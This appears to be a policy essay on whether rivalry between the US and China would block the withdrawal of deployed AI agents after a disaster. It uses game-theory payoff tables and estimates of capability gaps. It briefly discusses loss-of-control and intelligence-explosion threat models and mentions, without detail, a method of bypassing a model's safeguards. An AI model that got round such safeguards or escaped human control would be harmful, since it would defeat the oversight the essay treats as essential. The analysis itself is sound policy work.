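# Would rivalry between states prevent the withdrawal of AI after a disaster?

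## The claim that rivalry prevents withdrawal

Suppose that one country's hospitals, banks and power grid all depend on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. For a week, the agents order wrong doses, freeze payments and trip substations. Engineers can't explain the fault or promise that it is over. The government could order the agents shut off, but hospitals would then have to go back to paper records and overtime, payments would clear slowly, and the grid operator would need staff it dismissed years ago. Meanwhile, a rival state that runs similar agents has had no such failures and intends to keep using them.

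People often argue that a government would not order the withdrawal of AI after a disaster, or would not keep the order in place for long, because a rival state would gain from every day that only one side had its AI switched off. In 2026 politicians and AI executives repeatedly made versions of this argument, nearly always about developing new AI rather than AI already in use, for example in a hospital. This section needs separate terms for stopping development and withdrawing AI already in use.

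### Withdrawals, pauses and borderline cases

Withdrawal means taking AI systems already in use out of service, either entirely or for some uses. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing new AI models, and it leaves existing services running. The government in the example is considering a withdrawal. If it instead told its AI companies to stop training new models for a year, that would be a pause, and the faulty agents would keep running the grid.

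Most of the public debate is about pauses or milder measures. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause tells his opponent that people in both countries could keep using today's chatbots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prefers the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this means giving companies and outside evaluators enough time to make models safe, without halting training or technical progress. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed "while continuing to deploy AI". So when a politician rejects a slowdown because of China, it takes a further argument to show that rivalry would also prevent the withdrawal of the hospital agents.

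Either kind of stop can be unilateral, where one state or company stops without any commitment from rivals to do the same, or joint, where two or more rivals stop together, each on condition that the others comply.

Some cases are borderline under these definitions. For example, if the government leaves the agents in the banks and the grid but bars them from prescribing drugs, that is a withdrawal for one use, even though the same model keeps running everywhere else. The rival then gains at most what the prescribing agents were worth.

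A cancelled release is closer to a pause than to a withdrawal. A company that finds a fault in a finished model and never releases it takes nothing away from anyone, although the halt is permanent for that model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes slowing development from holding finished models back for longer tests. It uses "pacing" only for slower development, because capabilities inside the laboratories keep growing while a release is delayed. The difference hardly matters to someone who relies on an existing service, since that service stays the same in both cases. But recalling a new model after early customers have built it into their work is a withdrawal.

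Restricting foreign access is the hardest case to classify. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), compliance meant disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* explains that the company could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time. This was a unilateral, partial withdrawal by the definition above, but it did not follow a disaster. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and an order aimed at foreigners may advance a country's position in a rivalry rather than weaken it. The case is good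 evidence that a government can take a major AI service away within hours, but much weaker evidence on whether fear of a rival would keep such a service running.

### Race pressure and warning shots

Race pressure is the incentive to keep developing or using AI because stopping would let a rival gain ground. People who expect governments to overcome this pressure often put their hope in a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of global catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger credible.

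*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who objected, after the Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One observer sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that somebody will soon patch. The definition should therefore specify for whom an event is a warning shot. The week of failures might be one for the government that suffered it, while its rival sees only poor foreign engineering. Gwern also reserves the term for events in which nothing bad happened, but writers on AI governance commonly include real disasters, and the wider usage fits here.

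A shared incident is therefore a warning shot that rival states both regard as a danger to themselves. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a plausible candidate, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A deliberate attack by one state on the other would not easily fit the definition, because the attacker is unlikely to regard its own operation as a danger to itself.

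### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever withdraws loses ground to rivals that do not.
2. Rivals will not follow unless something binds them to.
3. The people who decide judge the lost ground to be worse than the danger of continuing.
4. A disaster does not change the first three premises enough to alter the decision.

Therefore nobody withdraws alone.

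"Ground" in the first premise covers economic output, customers, military and cyber strength, and the lead in building the next generation of AI. What a state loses also depends on how it stops. If it pauses development, it loses future models and the loss builds up over months, whereas a withdrawal removes services that people already use and will miss the same day. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, applied the premise to development when he said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China, a remark that Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Fewer statements apply the premise to AI already in use. Anthropic does so in its essay on two scenarios for 2028, where it argues that democracies must lead in AI "development and deployment".

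The premise that rivals will not follow can hold even if they bear no malice. A rival might welcome a general stop and still do best by continuing while the other side has stopped, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the rivals are companies or states also matters. A government can bind all the companies on its territory by law, so a firm that fears its domestic competitors could ask for a rule that covers everyone. States have no such authority above them and must rely on agreements that each can check. Amodei's plan makes the same distinction. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate with government support, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

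The third premise is about what decision-makers believe, so it can hold even if the belief is wrong. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), makes the same distinction about preventive attacks on AI projects. He says that whether states stay at peace depends on what leaders expect of a rival's AI, not on what it can actually do. Beliefs can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His refusal to stop therefore depends on an estimate of the danger, which a disaster could change.

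Without the fourth premise, the argument would describe only ordinary times and would not settle the hospital example. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives two reasons why even an attack on critical infrastructure might not turn a country against AI. By its analysis, the most likely response is to use more AI for defence, and if a foreign adversary carried out the attack, the public would direct its anger at that adversary and pay little attention to the technology. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain), adds that a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people may draw no lesson from it about superintelligence. That worry is about measures against future AI. In the hospital example, the order would remove the same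 systems that failed, so a government could act on the failure without any view about superintelligence.

The claim that rivalry prevents withdrawal rests on two assumptions: that whoever decides also weighs the rivalry, and that somebody is able to carry out the decision. A hospital director or a banking supervisor with the power to shut off a faulty agent under ordinary safety rules may never think about China. For an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that copies run beyond the developer's control, there may be no single party with the power to withdraw it. If such a model stayed in use after a disaster, rivalry need not be the reason.

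### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that rivalry prevents unilateral withdrawal altogether. If every suspended service counted as a withdrawal, a single counterexample would refute this, so a defender would presumably limit the claim to systems whose loss a rival could exploit. The weak form is that withdrawals happen, but rivalry makes them narrower, shorter or later. The government in the example might switch off the hospital agents but not the grid agents, bring everything back after four days, or wait for a second bad week before acting.

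If the strong form of the claim is true, plans for switching off AI are close to useless until rivals have an agreement. If only the weak form is true, such plans are still useful, and planners need to estimate how much harm the agents would do during the delay or after an early return to use.

The weak form is also harder to test, because it requires comparing what a government did with what it would have done without the rival. For example, Washington lifted the June order less than three weeks after issuing it, having already let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions back onto Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, credited Anthropic's steps to address the risks, Financial Express reports, but he also wrote of strengthening "America's leadership in AI". The second remark may reflect rivalry, but it doesn't show how long the suspension would have lasted if the United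 States had no competitor.

### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

The United States and China are the rivals that matter most in this debate. President Donald Trump opposes calls to slow AI development and has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) recounts in *AI slow down*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants AI laboratories held to account for what they make but considers it important to stay ahead of China. Before his September 2026 summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi was more guarded. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him on a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Neither leader was proposing in these statements to switch off any AI.

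In Qi's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Chinese experts suspect that both sides of the American debate, those who want to slow down and those who refuse a moratorium, aim to contain China. If officials in Beijing agree, they will treat an American call for restraint as a tactic, which would make them less likely to follow it without a binding agreement.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the American companies most prominent in the argument, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. ChinaTalk estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States. Amodei supports pacing AI development on the condition that Beijing does not overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with Amodei on the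 need for pacing.

Campaigners for a pause accept that a one-sided stop would be weak and treat this as the reason to seek a joint one, though their opponents often overlook this. In statements collected by Astral Codex Ten, the activist group PauseAI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs, and Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop research alone and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, also thinks the competitive pressure is real and says it already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He proposes baseline standards, with verification and incentives to comply.

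Others deny that a country would lose as much by stopping or slowing as the argument supposes. *America First* points out that the need for global coordination depends on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. ChinaTalk concludes that it could do so and keep more of its lead than many people think. Parrack takes a similar view, arguing that the country's real advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power. However, all three are writing about development, and Parrack explicitly assumes that deployment continues, so their reasoning does not directly apply to a government that is switching services off.

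Other critics dispute that racing is the safer course. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. It cites, among other works, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman on why a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, and a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the AI race under the heading "the most dangerous fiction". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model in which self-interest alone can sustain a mutual pause if the winner of the race would not end up too far ahead of the loser.

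Some also doubt the premise about disasters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in the late 2020s in which the United States and China both have national AI projects and a rogue AI system takes down critical infrastructure, causing hundreds of deaths. Governments recognise the attack as a warning shot and agree on measures to reduce the race pressure between them. The paper presents this scenario as plausible, but not as its main prediction. Its example of such a measure is a limit on the size of new training runs, which would not remove the AI already used in hospitals, banks and power grids.

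## What a state or firm would lose by withdrawing alone

The argument's opening premise is that whoever withdraws AI loses ground to rivals that keep it. This relative loss is the only part that rivalry explains. Whoever withdraws also suffers an absolute loss, because they give up the services, income and defences that depended on the AI. If the government in the example switches off its hospital agents, nurses go back to paper and patients wait longer, and this would happen even if no other country had AI.

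### Weighing the losses against the harm

Call the absolute loss A and the relative loss R, and let H be the total harm to expect if every country keeps its systems running. H is future harm. Switching the agents off won't undo the week of failures, though that week may raise the government's estimate of H. A country that stops alone averts only a share of H, called s here, because other countries' systems may fail in ways that reach across borders. Stopping alone pays if

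s × H > A + R

A joint stop, on this simple account, averts all the harm and lets nobody gain ground, so it pays if

H > A

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 100, A is 40, R is 50 and s is 0.6. If the government stops alone, it averts 60 in harm but loses 90, so it does better to keep the agents running. If it stops together with its rivals, it averts 100 and loses 40, so stopping is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose that dependence grows until A is 120, perhaps because the hospitals have dismissed everyone who knew how to work without the agents. An agreement with rivals still removes R but doesn't reduce A, so the government would lose 120 by stopping jointly and 170 by stopping alone. Both losses exceed the harm averted, so neither option is worthwhile.

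The result also depends heavily on s. If the faulty agents endanger only the country that runs them, s is close to 1. With the original losses, that country would then lose 100 by keeping the agents and 90 by withdrawing them, so its government should withdraw alone, even though its rival would gain. This is probably the more realistic case for agents that order wrong doses in one country's hospitals. A figure like 0.6 fits a danger that any country's AI could cause for everyone, such as agents that break into foreign networks. At 0.6, with the other numbers unchanged, withdrawing alone is better only if R is below 20.

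The joint case is also simplified, because R falls to zero only if both sides lose equally. A rival whose hospitals hardly use agents would lose little in a joint withdrawal and would still gain relative to the other side.

### How far ahead the leaders are

R is hard to measure for AI already in use. The closest figures are estimates of how many months ahead the best models are, and these are mainly relevant to pauses.

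The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single index of model capability. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk similarly estimates a gap of six or seven months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The two comparisons overlap because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, though some Chinese models are closed. Between January 1 and May 28, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model passes if it beats the older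 leader in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The gap was also 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points amount to about seven months of progress. The same index therefore gives a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the lag is hard to measure partly because companies release models weeks or months apart. An analyst therefore has to compare the trailing model with the nearest leading model above or below it, or fit smooth lines through both sides' scores.

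Other estimates cover only cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models four months older on 70 short cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI cautions that open-weight models may or may not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

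The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, reached similar figures. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier. CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

Some observers think most of this lead vanished in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model "all but erased" the American lead, and cited front-end coding tests in which it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, and the article cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American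 Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China has caught up. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a large gap in cyber exploits. CAISI based its own cyber estimate for the model on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wide margin of error. These coding and cyber tests are too narrow to settle who leads overall.

Public scores may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares private benchmarks with public ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On a public test of graduate-level science, it scored 91.4, close to the 92.9 of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 41.7 to Mythos Preview's 80.1.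 The science scores are near the test's maximum, which may explain part of the contrast. Epoch AI adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, which would also hide some of their lead.

The table shows how a stop would change these leads. It assumes that every leading developer on the stopping side halts all progress while rivals continue at their old pace.

| Lead | Source | Before the stop | After one month | After six months |
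|---|---|---|---|---|
| US over China, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Closed over open-weight, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months behind |
| Closed over open-weight, cyber only | AISI | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 6 months | between 2 months behind and 1 month ahead |
| US over China after Kimi K3 | Flanders-China | about 2 weeks | about 2 weeks behind | about 5½ months behind |

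A one-month stop would change the lead by less than the estimates of it differ, so it would be hard to detect on most of these figures. A six-month stop would erase nearly all of the American lead or put the United States behind. If only one American company stopped, the national lead would fall no further than the next American company's lead.

These subtractions probably overstate the loss, because following a leader is easier than leading. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the allegation is true, a halt at Anthropic would also slow Moonshot, though the allegation alone is not enough to estimate by how much.

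A country that is already behind would widen the gap by pausing alone. If China stopped for six months, its average lag would grow from seven months to 13, which is still within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. China has survived gaps of that size, although the same gap could matter more once AI systems are stronger.

### Withdrawals and pauses cost different things

If the United States switched off its hospital agents for six months while its laboratories kept training new models, its seven-month lead might not shrink. Its losses relative to rivals would be lower output, weaker defences and fewer customers.

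A withdrawal can still slow the developer's own progress indirectly, because income from services helps pay for training. But it can also slow the rival. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, mention accusations that one company distilled another's model through ordinary customer access. Unlike a pause in training, taking a model out of service cuts off that access.

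Cyber defence is a harder case. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders can use the strongest closed models for a few months before attackers get comparable ones without safeguards. A government that took those models away from its defenders for six months would use up most or all of that time, and attackers would keep the open-weight copies they had already downloaded.

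Withdrawing AI that does AI research is almost the same as pausing AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If such agents double the speed of a laboratory's research, then in six months without them the laboratory makes only three months' worth of progress at its usual pace, and loses three months of its lead. The loss is two months if the agents make research 50% faster, and four and a half months if they make it four times as fast. The loss could be larger if the rival's agents were speeding up its research more each month, because the rival would then progress faster during the withdrawal than before it.

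A government could avoid this loss by exempting the laboratories' internal agents from the order. But if the fault lies in the underlying model, the laboratories' copies have it too.

### Whether coming second is ruinous

How much a lost month matters depends on what the leader can do with its lead. Some people expect that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. AGI here means AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive field.

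*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for this view before arguing against it. The argument is that AGI could automate most labour, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up technological progress. The resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. A short lead might be enough if AI systems repeatedly built better AI systems, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of the coming decade has reportedly been influential in American policy circles, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. If he is right, R is enormous, and only a danger of similar size could justify stopping alone.

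Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast even a very capable AI could get them built. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI advances are rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

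The laggard could also try to keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model. Stopping a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state takes the highest of five security levels, and AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third. If the laggard feared imminent defeat, it could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion also makes it more likely that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the same two philosophers wrote with Matthew Rendall, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against an adversary with superintelligence.

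Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede several of the other side's replies. Better algorithms might let each system design a more efficient successor without much more data or computing power, so a lead could grow quickly. AI might also help companies secure their models against theft. How far a state would go to stop a rival's project is uncertain. The two philosophers call none of their own points conclusive. Their argument from sabotage is also not very reassuring, since a world in which the state that is behind survives by bombing data centres is dangerous for both states.

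Their paper also supports stopping alone less than its title suggests. They score the possible outcomes for two countries, and the country that holds back while the other races gets the worst score in every version. They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that no country can be certain of this, and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also deny that a race to AGI was under way in 2025, citing low government investment among other things.

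Both sides' accounts suggest that a leader about seven months ahead could stop for one month without losing too much, unless an intelligence explosion has already begun. Whether it could stop for six months depends on how far ahead the rival would need to be to dominate, and nobody has good evidence on that.

### What a firm would lose

A firm weighs the same losses differently. Most of the harm from faulty hospital agents falls on patients, and a purely self-interested firm counts only what it loses itself through damages, penalties or a worse reputation. Its s is also smaller, because its competitors may be selling agents with similar faults.

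The relative loss may be larger for a firm than for a state, because customers can leave. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Open-weight replacements are also cheaper. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates a cost per task of $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. In a similar comparison, the figures were $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Other companies that host the open-weight models may charge different prices. Customers with harder work might find these models inadequate and switch to another closed American model.

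Customers who left might not return when the service resumed. AISI lists as one benefit of open-weight models that a provider cannot change or discontinue them, and a firm that withdraws a model reminds its customers of this advantage.

A withdrawal could cost some companies far more in market value than in lost sales. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. At the 2025 rate, a month without revenue would cost it about $9 million, while a 1% fall in its market value would cost shareholders $650 million. Z.ai is an extreme case, but any company whose value depends on expected growth has reason to fear a withdrawal that makes investors doubt that growth.

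Losing staff is more of a concern when a firm pauses training than when it withdraws a product, because after a withdrawal its researchers still have work to do, including finding the fault. Some of them may leave during a long pause, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still moves between leading laboratories and between countries. A researcher who joins a competitor takes knowledge that the firm will not get back when it resumes training.

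A government order for every domestic firm to stop would remove much of this relative loss, because customers and staff could not move to a domestic competitor that was still operating. Customers could still switch to foreign services or run open-weight models themselves.

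## When it pays to stop alone and when only together

A government that weighs its losses also has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the trust game. In both, two countries may keep their AI running even though each would prefer that both stopped. If a country were sure that its rival had stopped, it would continue anyway in a prisoner's dilemma but would stop too in a trust game.

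### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In the hospital agents example, each country faces an expected harm of 100, an absolute loss of 40 from withdrawing and a relative loss of 50 from withdrawing alone. Suppose 60 of the harm to each country comes from its own agents and 40 from its rival's. The table shows how much better or worse off each country is than if both continue. The first number in each cell is the country's own result and the second is its rival's.

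| | Rival withdraws | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country withdraws | 60, 60 | −30, 90 |
| Country continues | 90, −30 | 0, 0 |

A country that continues while its rival withdraws is 90 better off than if both had continued, because the rival's withdrawal spares it 40 in harm and gives it an advantage worth 50. Continuing beats withdrawing by 30 whatever the rival does. So both continue, and neither gets the 60 that each would have gained if both had withdrawn. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, since a country that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 30 for whoever continues.

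Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing to AGI but find the same structure in it. They illustrate that case by scoring the outcome for one side at 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

Now suppose either country's agents could cause nearly all the harm alone, for example by breaking into networks on both sides of the border. The first withdrawal then averts only 5 of the 100, and the second averts the other 95. The losses are the same as before.

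| | Rival withdraws | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country withdraws | 60, 60 | −85, 55 |
| Country continues | 55, −85 | 0, 0 |

This is a trust game. If the rival withdraws, the country gets 60 by withdrawing too and only 55 by continuing. If the rival continues, the country does better to continue as well, because withdrawing alone would give it −85. Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both continue. The trust game has a second one, in which both withdraw, and both countries prefer it.

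They may still fail to reach it. With these numbers, a country gains only 5 by withdrawing if its rival also withdraws, and loses 85 if its rival continues. It should therefore withdraw only if it is at least 94% sure that its rival will too (85 divided by 90).

The two tables differ in how much harm the first withdrawal averts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country's withdrawal averts 60 whether it comes first or second, so the rival's choice doesn't affect what the country should do. In the trust game, most of the harm disappears only when the last dangerous system is off. Agents that harm only patients in their own country fit neither table. With these losses, a government should withdraw such agents whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust the rival.

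### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that depends on the same distinction. Two countries each decide once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI. Being first is worth more than being second, but the second country still gains something because it can adopt the technology later.

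If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is somewhere between 0 and 50%. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost for the added danger, even if the careful country wins. Leaving that cost aside, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by

(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second)

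If this gain is larger than the shared loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game whose payoffs are ranked as in the trust game, and mutual restraint is stable.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and x is 30%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two sizes of the shared cost.

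| Shared cost | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 |

A country would rather accelerate alone than join in restraint if the cost is 1, but would rather join if the cost is 3. The gain divided by the cost is also the minimum confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back before it does the same. That minimum is 53% at a cost of 3 and 10% at a cost of 16.

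In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, however great the harm might be. This is because they assume that one accelerating country creates the whole danger, so a country that stops alone averts no harm. They acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one, and that this would change the game. The model therefore supports the premise that nobody stops alone, but only for dangers that a single reckless country could create in full.

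### Whether the race is a trust game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game (they say "trust dilemma"). Their argument starts from two assumptions made by people who favour racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

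The first danger is war. A state that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The second is loss of control, because a system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it. Third, a system under full control would still give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

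If a race leads to all of this, each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and would race only because it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. At those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold is this low only because the payoff for mutual restraint is so much larger than the others. In the trust game between the two hospital systems, where mutual restraint was only slightly better than continuing alone, the same calculation gave 94%.

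Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for the racer. If she is right, a state might be better off stopping regardless of what its rival did.

Opponents reply that a state could gain too much by breaking an agreement, and that its rival might never recover. Aschenbrenner thinks leaders who took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could put them at a permanent disadvantage. He expects each side to be tempted to break any agreement and to fear that the other will, which would make restraint extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash objects to comparisons with nuclear weapons. A country that holds back from using its nuclear weapons can still retaliate if attacked, but one that keeps a promise not to build superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with once its rival has built one and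 controls it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and answers with a short calculation. Suppose the rival has stopped. If the country stops too, nothing happens and it gets 0. If it builds, it either wins or loses control. It prefers to stop when the chance of losing control is greater than

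value of winning ÷ (value of winning + badness of doom)

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash supposes. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how much a country would suffer if its rival won, so the fear of losing can never turn this trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Ash's worry still matters, though, because the more a country fears losing to its rival, the more it must trust that rival before it stops. If winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of losing control is 20%, the essay's payoffs imply that a country that values losing to its rival at −1 should stop when it is at least 44% sure that the rival will stop too. If it values losing at −5, it must be 71% sure. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, distrust leads the United States to build superintelligence.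 It sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory just as bad as losing control.

The essay's reply therefore rebuts the claim that racing is always the better choice, but not the claim that rivals will distrust each other. It also treats a country as one person. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from ageing and death may accept a danger that the country as a whole would not.

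### Thresholds in a model with a frontrunner

The models so far treat the two countries as equals and mostly assume that a country that stops alone prevents no harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, changes both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. The danger depends only on the winner's choice, so a state that pauses alone prevents the harm that would have followed if it had raced and won.

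The model has the following ingredients:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, uses the same scale. With W = 1, a C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.
- The safety level, S, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of losing control, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. In return, racing makes a state more likely to win.
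- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how far a lead or extra speed decides the race. The larger it is, the closer the race is to a coin toss.
- The capability gap combines such things as computing power, research progress and national income. It is 0 at parity and has no unit, so nobody can convert a lead of seven months into it.

These combine into four possible outcomes. If C is low, both states race. If it is very high, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, the two may be in a trust game, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

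The paper's appendix gives the value of C at which each choice changes. With B = (1 − S) ÷ σ, and q for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, a state joins a mutual pause if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − S) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and pauses even though its rival races if

C ≥ S × W ÷ (1 − S) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

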